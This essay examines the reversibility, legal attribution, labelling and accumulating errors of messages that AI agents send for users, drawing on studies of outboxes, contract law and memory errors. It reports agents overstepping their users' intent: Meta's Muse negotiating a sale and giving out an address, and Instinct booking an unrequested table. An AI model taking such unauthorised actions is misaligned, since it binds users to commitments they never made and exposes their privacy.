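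Other researchers put email in the irreversible category. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) does so because the software can't restore the earlier situation by itself. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, propose a scale from R0 to R4 for how far agents' actions can be undone. On their scale, an action is fully restorable only if the system has a complete record of the earlier state, the user or agent can restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. They put any message meant for outsiders in R4, the least recoverable class, even if the sender can delete the stored copy.

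Whether a message is labelled "compensable" or "irreversible" can determine whether an agent sends it first and corrects it later. "Irreversible" seems the safer default for messages sent on a user's behalf, because the definition of a compensable action uses "acceptable" to mean acceptable under the user's instructions, and the recipient may disagree. For example, if a client has turned down another supplier because the agent quoted a wrong price, a correction satisfies the user's instructions but leaves the client worse off.

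Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge a gap in their scale. If an action changes a record and notifies people as a side effect, its class depends only on whether the record can be restored. An agent that moves a meeting can move it back, but the calendar may have already emailed everyone invited, and some of them may have rearranged their day. Recoverability is also hard to judge consistently. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the pair's draft labels, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions, 67 tools moved to a less recoverable class, partly because of different assumptions about who might see a change.

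Systems that rely on compensation need to have the compensating action ready. *POLAR* (2026) describes SagaLLM, a 2025 system that prepares compensating actions when it plans a task and runs them in reverse order if a step fails. This makes sense for bookings, but the compensating action for an email is another message in the user's name, which can contain its own mistakes and can't be taken back either. A user who would want to review the original should also want to review the correction.

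Several systems from 2026 hold email back instead. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that books a flight, a hotel and a car and then emails a confirmation. Atomix makes the reservations immediately because it can cancel them, sometimes for a fee. It holds the email and tells the agent that the message is queued. If the flight booking fails, Atomix cancels the other reservations and discards the email. It sends the email once everything has succeeded and no earlier work can still interfere. In a test, it sent all 500 emails that should have gone out and none of the 500 that shouldn't have.

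This result depends on developers having labelled the email tool correctly. Atomix checks whether the agent's other steps have finished without conflict, not whether the email is accurate, so an email that confirms the right booking at the wrong price would still go out. Developers can add their own check at the same point, but Mohammadi and colleagues leave its design to them.

*Cordon* (2026) uses a similar outbox, which records whether each message is pending, released or cancelled and can hold one for the user's approval. *CoAgent* (2026), a paper on several agents working at once, requires every tool to have a way to reverse its effects, except for external email and payments, which it blocks until the agents whose work comes first have finished. None of these systems can retrieve a message after releasing it.

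When an agent runs continuously, one wrong memory entry can lead to many messages. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with long-term memory, found that the ability to reverse the consequences of a bad entry was the rarest capability it examined. Most systems don't record which decisions relied on which entry. Without that record, a user who corrects an outdated price in the agent's memory can't tell which clients have already received the old one.

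### What the recipient still believes

When Outlook recalls a message, it normally deletes it without telling the recipient. Microsoft found that this confused people who had already seen the message and later couldn't find it. Since 2024, administrators have been able to turn on notices, either for every recalled message or only for those the recipient had read. The evidence of confusion is customer feedback, not an experiment, so it doesn't show how many people were confused or what they concluded. But it points to the main weakness of silent deletion, which is that recipients who read the message still know what it said and haven't been told it was wrong.

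Telling them may not be enough either. People often continue to rely on information after learning that it was false, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. In a 1994 experiment, Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert had people read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. An early report mentioned cans of paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one said the closet had been empty. When asked about the fire, many participants still blamed the paint and gas, even though they remembered the correction. They did so less when the reports gave another cause, such as arson. Later studies have generally found that corrections reduce the influence of false information without removing it.

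Those participants were reading about an invented fire and had nothing at stake, whereas Priya has good reason to remember whether she has a chair for her committee. A clear correction should therefore settle that question, but it may not change what she inferred from the first message. She might still think that the user likes committee work and ask again next year. The fire experiment suggests that a correction should include the reason for the mistake. "My assistant accepted on the basis of something I told it two years ago" gives her another explanation for the first email, which "Please ignore my last message" does not.

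Silent deletion is best when the recipient hasn't opened the message, but the sender often can't know whether they have. If they have read it, its disappearance may look like an attempt to hide something. Deletion also removes the text they would need to check what they were told.

A visible edit corrects the message, but the recipient may not look at it again. Apps also differ in whether they show what changed. WhatsApp only marks the message "edited", so the recipient can't tell whether the sender fixed a comma or changed a price, whereas an iMessage recipient can open the earlier version and compare.

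An explicit correction is a new message, so it works on any service at any time, and it can explain what went wrong. It also draws attention to an error the recipient might never have noticed. A typo isn't worth that interruption, but a wrong price, date or promise is worth correcting despite the user's embarrassment, because the recipient may act on it. Deleting the message and sending a correction can work well together if the correction states what the deleted message said.

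### A wrong price, after ten seconds, ten minutes and two days

Suppose the agent sends a client a quote of $4,200 for a job that should cost $5,200, because it used last year's price list.

Ten seconds after the quote is sent, a Gmail user who chose a cancellation period of 20 or 30 seconds can still press "Undo", and the client will never know about the quote. To do this, the user must be at the screen and read the figure almost immediately. On WhatsApp or iMessage, the quote is already on the client's phone. The user can delete it, but the client will see that a message was removed and may have read the price in a notification. The time limits in these products were designed around human readers, and an agent that reads the client's mail could accept the offer within those ten seconds.

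Ten minutes after sending, the user can no longer withdraw the message in Gmail. Outlook recall will fail unless the client's organisation has agreed to accept recalls from the user's organisation. On iMessage it is too late to unsend the message, but the user can still edit the price, although the client can view the original. On WhatsApp the user can either edit or delete the message. If they only edit it, a client who has already read "$4,200" may not notice the new figure.

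Whichever service they used, the user should now send a correction that names the error, explains it and gives the right price, such as: "The quote I sent ten minutes ago was wrong. It used last year's rates. The correct price is $5,200." The client has probably done little with the figure yet, so the correction should cause only brief disappointment. But the first number mentioned in a negotiation tends to pull later ones towards it, and the client may now regard $5,200 as an increase.

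After two days, the choice of app hardly matters. WhatsApp's time limit for deletion is about to expire, and both editing windows closed long ago. Outlook might still allow a recall between two organisations that have arranged it, but the client may have forwarded the quote to their finance department by hand, and the recall would not remove that copy. Deleting the original would also be a mistake, because the client may have set a budget or turned down another supplier because of the quote, and needs a record of the offer.

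The user therefore has more to do than on the first day. They should ask the client whether they have already acted on the price, and ask them to pass the correction on to anyone else who received the quote. If the client has turned down a competitor, the user might offer to do the job for $4,200 or to split the difference, whether or not the law would hold them to the original quote. The user also needs to correct the price list and search the sent folder for other quotes based on it, because an agent that answers every enquiry may have sent several in two days.

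## Who answers for what the agent said

Suppose the client accepts the $4,200 quote before the user notices the mistake. In most of the United States, the client would have a good argument that there is a contract at $4,200, even though the user never saw the quote and would have stopped it.

### Why the statement counts as the user's

An AI agent is not an agent in law, because legal agency is a relationship between two persons. One agrees to act on the other's behalf and under their control, owes them loyalty, and may have to pay for any losses. Deborah DeMott, who wrote the American Law Institute's current summary of agency law, argues in a forthcoming article that agentic AI is a tool its user deploys. Mik (2026) agrees in *A Warning on Agentic AI*, a review of that article, and adds that only legislators can make software a legal person, however complex the software becomes.

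This doesn't help the user, because if the agent is a tool, whatever it sends is the user's own act. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute, applies this reasoning to contracts. Every US state except New York has adopted it, according to the law firm Proskauer's commentary *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Section 9 attributes an electronic message to a person if it was that person's act, and under the official comments that includes anything the person's automated program does. Under section 14, two programs can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions, and so can a program and a human. According to the comments, the necessary intention comes from the decision to program and use the machine, so the user can't escape the contract by showing that nobody intended this particular quote.

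The drafters were thinking of programs that reorder stock when it runs low, but they foresaw software that might learn and devise its own instructions, and left courts free to adapt the definition. The client has no way of knowing how the user's software works. That is a strong reason to keep the risk with the user, even if the user argues that a language model quoting from the wrong price list is too different from a stock program for the same rule to apply.

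The Act covers only business, consumer and government transactions. A car sale between two private people counts, but a promise to chair a committee without pay probably doesn't, and neither does a post giving an opinion. Priya is therefore unlikely to have a legal claim if the user backs out, though she may have a fair complaint. Other laws, such as defamation law, can still apply to a post.

Outside the United States, the closest equivalent is the Model Law on Automated Contracting, which UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for trade law, adopted in 2024. It has legal force only where a country enacts it. Article 5 prevents anyone from rejecting a contract solely because no human reviewed it. Article 7 attributes an automated system's action according to any procedure the parties have agreed on. If there is none, it attributes the action to the person who used the system for that purpose,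 even if the result was unexpected. UNCITRAL's guide to the law suggests looking at who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. All three usually point to the user of a personal agent, although its maker also controls many of the settings.

Attribution only identifies the person behind a message. Other law determines what that person owes, and the Model Law leaves users free to bring claims against the company that supplied the system.

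### Recent disputes over personal agents

In September 2026 Matt Robb, a user of Meta's Muse, posted screenshots of what happened after he let the agent handle a Facebook Marketplace listing. Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, reports that Muse negotiated with a buyer, agreed a price, gave out Robb's address and arranged a pickup without him realising that someone was coming. Meta was investigating, and it was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions. Sataua (2026), in *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house*, treats the incident mainly as a privacy failure, which it was, but the incident also raises a question of contract. If Robb had refused to sell, the buyer could have pointed to an agreed price. Muse's permissions might have mattered little, because the buyer couldn't see them.

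The investor Jason Yeh had a smaller but more definite loss. In *Your AI assistant is acting in your name. Who signed off?*, Vogel (2026) reports that Yeh asked Instinct to find open dinner reservations, but it booked a table and left him with a $200 cancellation fee.

The most prominent court ruling on a personal agent concerns access to a website, not contracts. Perplexity's Comet Assistant shops on Amazon for its users, and Amazon sued the company under a federal anti-hacking law. On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted an order restricting the assistant. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the court's reasoning that the assistant is "a tool, not a person", so the user is the one who accesses Amazon's computers. The judges wrote that there was "little to no existing caselaw" on responsibility for such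 agents, and they limited their decision to the meaning of "access" under that law and a similar California one. FindLaw reports that on 18 August Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case.

The ruling fits the view of agents as tools, but it doesn't decide whether a user must honour an agent's promise. Eric Goldman, who runs the blog where McCarthy's article appeared, asks what the ruling means for Perplexity's users if Perplexity is not responsible. The court noted that Amazon can still regulate its users through its terms of service.

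### Mistakes by the user's own agent

Section 10 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act lets a person undo some mistakes they make while dealing with someone else's automated program. This right does not cover mistakes made by the person's own program.

| What went wrong | Right to undo it under section 10 |
| --- | --- |
| The client types 1,000 instead of 100 when ordering from the user's agent | Yes, if the agent gave no chance to prevent or correct the error, and the client reports it promptly, returns anything received and has had no benefit from it |
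| The user's agent quotes last year's price | No special right; the ordinary law of mistake applies |
| The user types the wrong price when instructing their own agent | No special right; the ordinary law of mistake applies |
| An error that an agreed checking procedure would have caught, if the client had followed it as the user did | Yes, for the user |

The right in the first row gives the user a reason to have their agent send the client a summary to confirm. A client who confirms the wrong number has had a chance to correct it, so they can no longer rely on section 10.

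For the $4,200 quote, the user must rely on the ordinary law of mistake. American courts rarely release someone from a contract because of their own mistake unless the other side knew or should have known about it, or enforcing the contract would be grossly unfair. Even then, the user must not be the one who bears the risk of such mistakes. A price of $4,200 just looks like a good deal for this job, whereas any client should suspect a mistake at $420.

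Article 8 of the Model Law, which countries can choose to leave out, takes a similar approach. The client can't rely on an automated action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the client knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it. The guide extends this to programming errors and interference by outsiders, which could matter if someone hijacks an agent. Vogel mentions a flaw in Muse's Mac app, since fixed, that could have let malicious software already on a computer hijack the agent. Under section 9 of the American statute, a user could also argue that a hijacker's message was not the user's act.

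Both rules depend partly on what the client knew. A standing instruction such as "ask me before mentioning money" helps show what the user expected, but the client has never seen it. A notice in the emails that the agent can't agree prices would protect the user much better.

### What courts may borrow from agency law

Courts may still borrow ideas from agency law, such as apparent authority, when an agent's messages conflict with its user's instructions. Under apparent authority, a person who employs a human agent can be responsible for a deal the agent had no permission to make, if the employer's own conduct led the other side to reasonably believe the agent had it. For example, a firm that introduces someone as its sales manager can't get out of a deal by citing a secret limit on the prices that person may offer.

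DeMott suggests that apparent authority could help establish liability when people present software to others as acting for them. Mik has two doubts. First, if the agent is a tool, its user is already responsible without apparent authority. Second, apparent authority requires the other side to see two parties, an agent and the person behind it, and customers may not distinguish a company from its bot. The second doubt applies more strongly to delegated speech, because an email from the user's own account, signed with the user's name, gives the client no hint of an agent whose authority they might question. If the email includes a notice that an assistant wrote it, apparent authority fits better.

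Ratification is approval after the fact. A person can adopt an unauthorised deal by saying so, by behaving as though it were valid, or by staying silent when a reasonable person would object. They generally have to know the important facts, though a court might still hold someone to the deal if they had good reason to check and chose not to. Suppose the user reads the agent's log on Monday, sees the $4,200 quote and takes a deposit from the client on Tuesday. Even if the quote didn't bind them on Sunday, taking the deposit probably does. Saying nothing for two weeks would also be risky, especially if the user knew the client was turning other suppliers away.

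A log therefore creates a legal risk as well as a chance to correct errors, since a user who has read it can't claim ignorance. That risk is a poor reason to leave the log unread, because the agent's statements may bind the user anyway, and a user who never looks can't correct the price before the client accepts.

The law of notice determines what each side counts as knowing. If the user tells the client that the agent may not agree prices, the client can't later claim to have believed otherwise. A human agent's knowledge also usually counts as the employer's. DeMott sees some advantage in applying this rule to AI because it could simplify litigation. Mik is wary because a user might then count as knowing everything the system processed or could have inferred, and it is hard to establish what a neural network "knows".

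Mik's worry is less serious for ordinary email, because the client's message sits in the user's own account. The American statute generally treats an email as received once it reaches the account a person uses for such messages, even if nobody reads it. If the client writes that the deadline has moved to Friday and the agent files the message away, the user will have trouble arguing that the client never told them.

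### Taking back an offer

Withdrawal has a narrower meaning in contract law than in a messaging app. The clearest rule is in article 15 of the UN sales convention, which covers many sales of goods between businesses in different countries. An offer takes effect when it reaches the other side, and the sender can withdraw it if the withdrawal arrives before the offer or at the same time. A phone call could overtake a letter, but an email arrives within a second, so a later message can't overtake it. A hold period gives the user some time to stop an offer, as slow post once did.

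After the offer has arrived, the user may still be able to revoke it under article 16 if the revocation reaches the other side before they send their acceptance. The user loses this right if the offer shows that it will stay open, which a fixed period for acceptance can do, or if the other side has reasonably relied on it staying open. An agent that adds "this price is good for 30 days" may therefore prevent the user from correcting the price.

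The user has even less time to withdraw an acceptance. Under the convention, an acceptance completes the contract when it arrives, and the user can withdraw it only if the withdrawal arrives before it or at the same time. If the agent accepts the client's offer by email, the user has almost no time to act.

The convention excludes most services and purchases for personal use, so national law would usually govern the $4,200 job. American law generally lets people revoke an offer until the other side accepts it, except in some cases where they promised to keep it open or the other side relied on it. The outcome also depends on whether the quote was an offer. "The job will cost $4,200, let me know if you want to go ahead" probably is one, while "jobs like this usually cost around $4,200" probably isn't. Agents that write warm, decisive emails are more likely to write the first kind of sentence.

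Using a recall feature doesn't change any of this. If Outlook deletes an unread offer from the client's mailbox, the offer may already have legally reached the client. They can hardly accept an offer they never saw, but if they did read it, they need a clear message that it no longer stands.

### False information that isn't an offer

A user can also owe money for a false statement that was never part of a contract. The best-known chatbot case is an example, although it involved a company. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt was booking flights after a grandmother's death and asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. It linked to a page on the airline's website with the opposite rule. Moffatt bought the tickets and applied in time, but the airline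 refused a refund.

Tribunal member Rivers (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, had to decide whether what the airline's chatbot told Moffatt was negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it had been careless, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told people. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, and that customers don't have to check one part of the site against another. Rivers awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages.

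The decision comes from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia and doesn't bind other courts. Its reasoning would apply fairly well to a freelancer whose agent answers clients' enquiries. The freelancer has a commercial relationship with the clients, who reasonably rely on the answers, and a correct price on the freelancer's website wouldn't excuse a wrong one in an email. The reasoning applies much less well to a personal email, because friends don't usually owe each other this duty.

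Air Canada lost its case partly because it hadn't taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. Reviewing an agent's messages before they are sent could help a user show such care, but only if the user does more than click to approve them.

### How recipients react when they learn that AI wrote a message

Most bad emails never lead to a legal claim, but they can still damage a relationship. In the largest study of recipients cited here, Duke University researchers surveyed 1,455 people from the health system's patient advisory committee, according to Medical Economics' *Patients prefer AI portal messages* (2025). They rated AI-written replies slightly higher than human ones for satisfaction, usefulness and how cared for they felt. Satisfaction fell slightly when they were told that AI had written a reply, but more than 75% were satisfied regardless of who wrote it or what the researchers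 disclosed.

These differences are small, and a patient mainly wants a correct and considerate answer. Someone who receives an apology or a letter of condolence also cares whether the sender made an effort, so disclosure could matter far more to them. The study varied who wrote the message and whether patients knew, but not whether a doctor had read it first, so it can't show whether "AI wrote this and I checked it" reassures people more than "AI wrote this".

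Experiments outside medicine suggest that suspicion of AI use matters too. In a 2023 study, Jess Hohenstein and colleagues had pairs of people talk in a chat app that could suggest replies. People saw their partners as more cooperative when the partners used more of the suggestions, but thought less of partners they suspected of using them. In a 2019 study by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues, people rated profiles of Airbnb hosts. Participants who were told that humans wrote all the profiles trusted them about as much as those who were told that AI wrote them all. When participants believed the set was mixed, they distrusted the profiles they thought AI had written.

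Some of the mail that agents write today is labelled as such, and some is not. An honest user who labels these messages may be trusted somewhat less than one who doesn't, at least until the unlabelled messages turn out to contain mistakes.

### Labels that show who wrote a message

*Honest labels for AI-assisted correspondence* (2026) describes one person's attempt to label messages honestly. Its author once worked with senior executives who wrote some of their letters personally and dictated others. For other letters, they gave staff only a direction, such as "reply warmly, decline the date", and they never saw the rest. None of the letters carried a label, and the system worked because trained staff almost never invented a fact and were accountable for what they sent.

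The author now sorts messages into three categories. Messages the author writes and sends personally have no agent label, even if AI helped with the draft. If an agent polishes and delivers the author's own words, the signature reads "I wrote this with my Ragenie" (one of the author's tools). If an agent composes the message from an instruction or a standing rule, the signature includes "my Ragbot handled this one for me".

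A label may claim only what happened. The author tried to write a version of "I wrote this" for unread messages and gave up because every attempt contradicted itself. The most popular label among the Duke patients, preferred by a third of them, was "This message was written by Dr. T with the support of automated tools". This is accurate if Dr. T rewrote the draft but misleading if Dr. T only approved it.

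These labels show recipients whose words they are reading, but not whether the user has checked them. The author's settings require seeing the exact text of every agent-written message before it goes out, but recipients would see the same label from someone who sent messages unchecked. An earlier version tried to describe the review process, but the author dropped it as too complicated and of no interest to recipients. The author is probably right about scheduling emails. But for Priya, who has to decide whether to stop looking for a chair, "I have read this" is more useful than knowing who chose the words.

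Users can also forget labels or leave them off. Some software adds its own, such as the "sent using" tag that the author's Slack connector puts on agent-sent messages. An automatic tag is harder to omit, but it doesn't show whether the user edited the message carefully or never saw it.

### Whether a review button mainly moves blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having little control over it. In Elish's account, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A control panel light led operators to think that a valve had closed, when it showed only that the system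 had sent the signal to close it. Much of the early blame fell on the operators.

The objection to review buttons follows the same pattern. A company knows that its agent sometimes makes false statements, so it adds an "approve" button. The user presses it forty times a day, and when a wrong price gets through, the company has a record of the user's approval. The physicians who reviewed drafted replies missed two thirds of the errors, which suggests that users can have very little real control over what they approve.

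The objection is weaker as an account of what the user owes the client, because the law of attribution can make the user responsible for the quote with or without the button. But a careless approval may leave the user worse off legally than if the agent had sent the quote without asking. Someone who approved "$4,200" will struggle to argue under article 8 that they couldn't have expected it, and the approval is also evidence that they knew the terms.

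The objection is stronger when the user wants the agent's maker to share the loss. Vogel, who runs the AI governance group EqualAI, describes a crisis simulation the group held with senior executives. The fictional company's contracts with AI suppliers didn't specify who answers for an agent's errors, and people had assumed someone was responsible for oversight, but no one had assigned it. If a real dispute involved such a gap, an approval record would be convenient evidence against the user. Vogel says California law now prevents companies from avoiding civil liability by arguing that their AI acted autonomously. A company could still argue that the user approved the message.

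Defenders of review reply that without it, nobody stands behind the statement. This is mostly wrong as a claim about law, because users can be responsible for messages they never saw, but it has more force as a claim about what recipients want. If the user reads "I'd be happy to chair the committee" and sends it, Priya has that person's word. If the agent sends it alone, she has only a prediction of what the user would say, and no member of staff has put their own judgement behind it either. She still has only a prediction if the user presses a button to approve the message without reading it, but it looks like a promise. The reply is therefore a good argument for reading messages, but it supports approval buttons only if they lead people to read.

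A fairer division of blame would depend on what the user could see. If the prompt clearly showed the price and the user knew the right one, the user can reasonably be held to the approval. If the prompt hid a recipient, or the agent changed the text after approval, the maker should compensate the user, even if the client can still hold the user to the message. Kodathala and colleagues' system, which ties each approval to the exact text, would provide much of the evidence needed to tell which case applies.

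Responsibility is harder to assign when the user could have seen an error but might easily have missed it. Suppose an agent drafts a message with the wrong price, and the user approves it because the price looks plausible and this is their thirtieth approval that day. If a company's own tests show that most people approve a plainly dangerous command, it has little basis for treating a click on "approve" as proof of consent. Vogel wants companies to decide before release who investigates an agent's unauthorised actions, who can stop them and how users recover their losses. Those terms should also cover messages that a user approved but could easily have misread.

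## How unreviewed statements accumulate risk

An agent that answers mail every day makes hundreds of statements a year, and its user will check few of them. Risk can build up from the rest in four ways. Ordinary, unrelated mistakes add up. One false entry in the agent's memory can put the same false claim into dozens of messages. Recipients act on what they read and tell other people, so an old error is harder to undo than a new one. An agent can also take a series of steps that the user would have allowed individually but refused as a whole.

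### Twenty statements a week for a year

Suppose an agent makes n statements and a share e of them misrepresent the user. The user reviews a share r of the statements and catches a share d of the errors in those. If the user picks statements to review at random, the expected number of uncorrected misrepresentations is

n × e × (1 − r × d)

Suppose an agent makes 20 statements a week, 5% of them wrong, and its user reviews one statement a week and catches a third of the errors they review. These numbers are illustrative, and only the catch rate has some basis in evidence, since it is roughly that of the physicians in Biro and colleagues' simulation. Over a year, the agent makes 1,040 statements, of which 52 are wrong. The user reviews one statement in twenty, so a year of reviews corrects about one error (52 × 1/20 × 1/3) and leaves about 51.

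| What the user does | Errors left after a year |
| --- | --- |
| Reviews one random statement a week, catches a third of errors | 51 |
| Reviews one random statement a week, catches every error | 49 |
| Reviews all 1,040 statements, catches a third of errors | 35 |
| Reviews 52 statements, all of them wrong, catches a third of errors | 35 |
| Reviews one random statement a week, with an agent that errs half as often | 26 |

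Reading more carefully hardly helps a user who reads so few statements. Perfectly selecting the riskiest statements does as much good as reading all of them, with a twentieth of the work, but it requires a way to identify the wrong statements beforehand. It also requires the user to look back at earlier weeks. If errors fall at random, about 36% of weeks contain none, so a user who checks only the latest week's messages would have a wrong one to review in about 33 weeks of the year. This would leave about 41 errors, compared with 35 if the user also looked back.

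The formula is least reliable when errors are related. A user who misses a plausible false claim in one message will probably miss it in the next, so the second review catches fewer errors than the formula predicts. Errors that share a cause also arrive in clusters, which leaves the average at 52 a year but makes the number any one user sees less predictable. If errors were unrelated, a user would see between 38 and 66 in nearly every year. If they instead came from wrong memory entries that each cause 26 errors, one user could see none in a year and another could see 104.

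The one advantage of clusters is that catching a single copy can lead the user to the cause. With one random review a week, the user has roughly a 35% chance of catching at least one of 26 copies. How much that helps depends on whether they can find the other 25.

### One false entry in many messages

Suppose the agent's memory contains a two-year-old note that the user enjoys committee work. From this note alone, the agent could send three ordinary-looking replies that accept Priya's invitation, tell the treasurer the user is happy to stay on, and volunteer the user for a working group.

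*MemDoctor* (2026), a study of memory in agents that handle text and images, planted such errors in memory to measure how they spread. Entries with a wrong value in place of the right one raised the share of wrong answers by 43 percentage points, and 97% of the wrong answers quoted the planted entry. At the end of the dialogue, 80% of the distorted entries were still in memory. The increase in wrong answers was 68 points when the agent had no other evidence and 10 when other records or images supported the right answer. Errors about a user's opinions are probably closer to the first case. The agent can check a meeting time against the calendar, but a note about what the user enjoys may be the only evidence it has.

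A false entry in an agent's memory can also outlast its visible effects. In *When Errors Become Memories*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted one error at the third turn of simulated 15-turn conversations with two small language models, then compared the replies with those from clean versions. Just after the planting, the error appeared more often than in the clean versions, by 58 percentage points for one model and 64 for the other. Twelve turns later, the differences were 4 and 7 points. But the error faded more slowly from memory than from the replies, and direct questions could still bring it out after the models had stopped mentioning it. A user who skims last week's messages and finds no trace of an old mistake can't conclude that it is gone, because a later question on the same subject may revive it.

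The error gradually faded when the software rewrote a running summary of its memory after each turn, but persisted when it stored every exchange as a separate entry. This creates a tradeoff for designers of personal agents, because separate entries are much easier to inspect and correct.

### Recipients who build on the error

Xiao and colleagues also tested what happens when the next question is based on the error, as it would be if Priya wrote back to ask when the new chair could start. They planted the error, let the conversation continue briefly, and then tried different repairs. Restoring the correct memory removed 70.2% of the remaining effect, restoring the conversation removed 27.5%, and doing both removed 98.3%.

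For email, fixing the agent's memory probably isn't enough if the old thread is still in the inbox. The agent will read its own acceptance there, followed by Priya's thanks, which looks like confirmation. The two routes mostly overlapped and didn't amplify each other, so the experiment doesn't support the idea that errors compound by themselves. The importance of each route also varied by subject. Errors about plans changed later questions more than most errors did, and much of what people write to each other is about plans.

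This experiment can't show what people do outside the conversation, because another language model played the person asking the questions. Priya stops looking for a chair, announces the appointment and books a room for the handover. The people she tells have never heard from the agent, and the user has no list of them. In a business matter, the user's silence may also count as approval if the user knew about the message. If the 51 uncorrected errors in the example are spread evenly over the year, they are six months old on average by the end of it, which is long enough for others to have relied on them.

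### When many agents lean the same way

On a platform where agents speak for a whole group, errors can accumulate across users as well as over time. *HABERMOLT* reports signs that the language model, as well as the user, shapes agents' opinions. The team scored how similar the opinions within each deliberation were, with 1 as the highest possible score.

| How the agent produced the opinion | Mean similarity | Opinions |
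| --- | --- | --- |
| From memory, on Habermolt | 0.745 | 766 |
| By an agent hosted elsewhere | 0.747 | 107 |
| After interviewing the user on the topic | 0.649 | 33 |

In the most extreme deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the words "Technical safety governance is". All but one of the agents had at least 200 characters of notes about their users, so a lack of notes doesn't explain the repetition. Across the platform, agents with longer notes wrote opinions that were very slightly more like everyone else's (rank correlation 0.15). Habermolt's instructions, which require a clear claim in the first sentence, may have encouraged the shared opening. But agents hosted elsewhere, which could use other models and instructions, wrote opinions that were just as alike. The team therefore suspects that language models generally tend to write similar opinions on these topics.

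The interview figure is weak evidence. People who complete an interview may have stronger or more unusual views than people who don't, and they may have chosen more divisive topics. There were only 33 opinions, compared only within the same deliberation, so a few lively discussions could account for much of the gap. Opinions can also be worded similarly and still disagree, as with "a ban would protect children" and "a ban would not protect children". The scores don't show which opinions were accurate either, since similar opinions may reflect real agreement among users. A better test would have each person's agent write an opinion before and after an interview, then ask the person which one was right.

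If agents share a bias, a vote can produce the wrong result even when most of them represent their users correctly. Suppose 45 users prefer statement A and 55 prefer statement B. The agents' language model is biased towards A, so a fifth of the agents whose users prefer B rank A first. Those 11 errors are enough for A to win 56–44. If instead a fifth of the agents on each side are wrong, 20 agents misrepresent their users, but B still wins 53–47. Errors in both directions partly cancel out, and do so more reliably in larger groups, but adding people does not cancel a shared bias.

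The 89 users whose agents got it right in the first case would find nothing to correct, and the other 11 would each see what looks like an isolated mistake. *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026) notes more generally that when agents act on people's preferences, users who have no overview of other people's agents can't see a pattern that adds up to a substantial effect.

Interaction between agents may strengthen their biases. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which agents with assigned political positions drifted towards the model's own bias as they debated, and a 2025 study in which groups of agents developed biases that none of them had alone. Habermolt's agents read each other's opinions before they propose a statement for the group.

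The best comparison with a real group comes from a citizens' panel on whether South Korea should resume building two reactors at its Shin-Kori nuclear plant. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) built agents from panel members' survey records. The agents reproduced neither the panel's starting opinions nor the way those opinions changed. Before the agents received any information, the share in favour of resuming ranged from 29% to 89%. Giving each agent its panel member's actual first answer brought the final shares closer to the panel's, mostly because agents take the side they are told to take. This supports asking people about the topic itself, as Habermolt's interviews do, rather than inferring their views from what the agent has on file. However, nobody has shown that a bias shared by the agents changed the outcome of a deliberation on Habermolt.

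### Past opinions left standing

When a Habermolt user corrects an opinion, the correction usually carries over to the agent's later opinions but not to those it has already given in other deliberations. The team calls these earlier opinions "stranded", and the user has to find and revise each one by hand. At the time of the paper, the platform held 2,404 opinions from 159 agents, or about 15 each, so the task is still manageable for a typical user. It grows as an agent gives more opinions, so the people who use their agents most have the most to correct.

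The rankings that accompany stranded opinions still affect Habermolt's results, because the platform keeps recomputing those results from them. When someone proposes a new statement, the platform inserts it in the middle of every earlier agent's ranking, where it stays until that agent next runs and moves it. A user who last visited in March may therefore help decide between statements written in May, through a ranking based on a belief they have since corrected.

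The scheduled runs give an agent the means to update old opinions, but nothing directs it to the ones that relied on the corrected belief. The memory is a single block of text, and the platform has no record of which part of it led to which opinion. The team's proposed repair is to split the memory into separate units that users can inspect and edit, with links to the contributions each unit shaped. In practice this would involve four steps:

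1. The software stores each fact or view as its own entry, with a date and preferably the user's own words.
2. Whenever the agent writes a statement, the software records which entries it supplied for the purpose.
3. When the user corrects an entry, the software follows the links to every statement written from it, and to anything written from those statements.
4. The user goes through the resulting list and decides whether to revise each statement, send a correction to its recipient or leave it alone.

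Habermolt has not built this, but a similar system exists for chat histories. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) begins with evidence that ordinary deletion fails. ChatGPT and Copilot brought up facts they had been told to forget, and Gemini's earlier replies still revealed information from prompts the user had deleted. If a user says "I live in Paris" and later deletes the sentence, the model can still infer the location from its own suggestions about the city, which remain in the chat.

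Ohrimenko's system, DeLLM, keeps a graph of which messages the model had in front of it when it wrote each reply. The set of messages that depend on a message m is

Dep(m) = {m} ∪ Dep(m′) for every m′ written with m in view

so the software collects the replies that used m, then the replies that used those, until it finds no more. In a test with invented personal facts, an ordinary chatbot with memory still answered at least 96% of questions about facts the user had asked it to delete. With DeLLM the figure was 2.5%, and answers about other facts were as good as before. Deleting messages that merely resembled the request worked far less well. To match DeLLM, that method had to remove so much that accuracy on the remaining facts fell from 100% to 25.8%.

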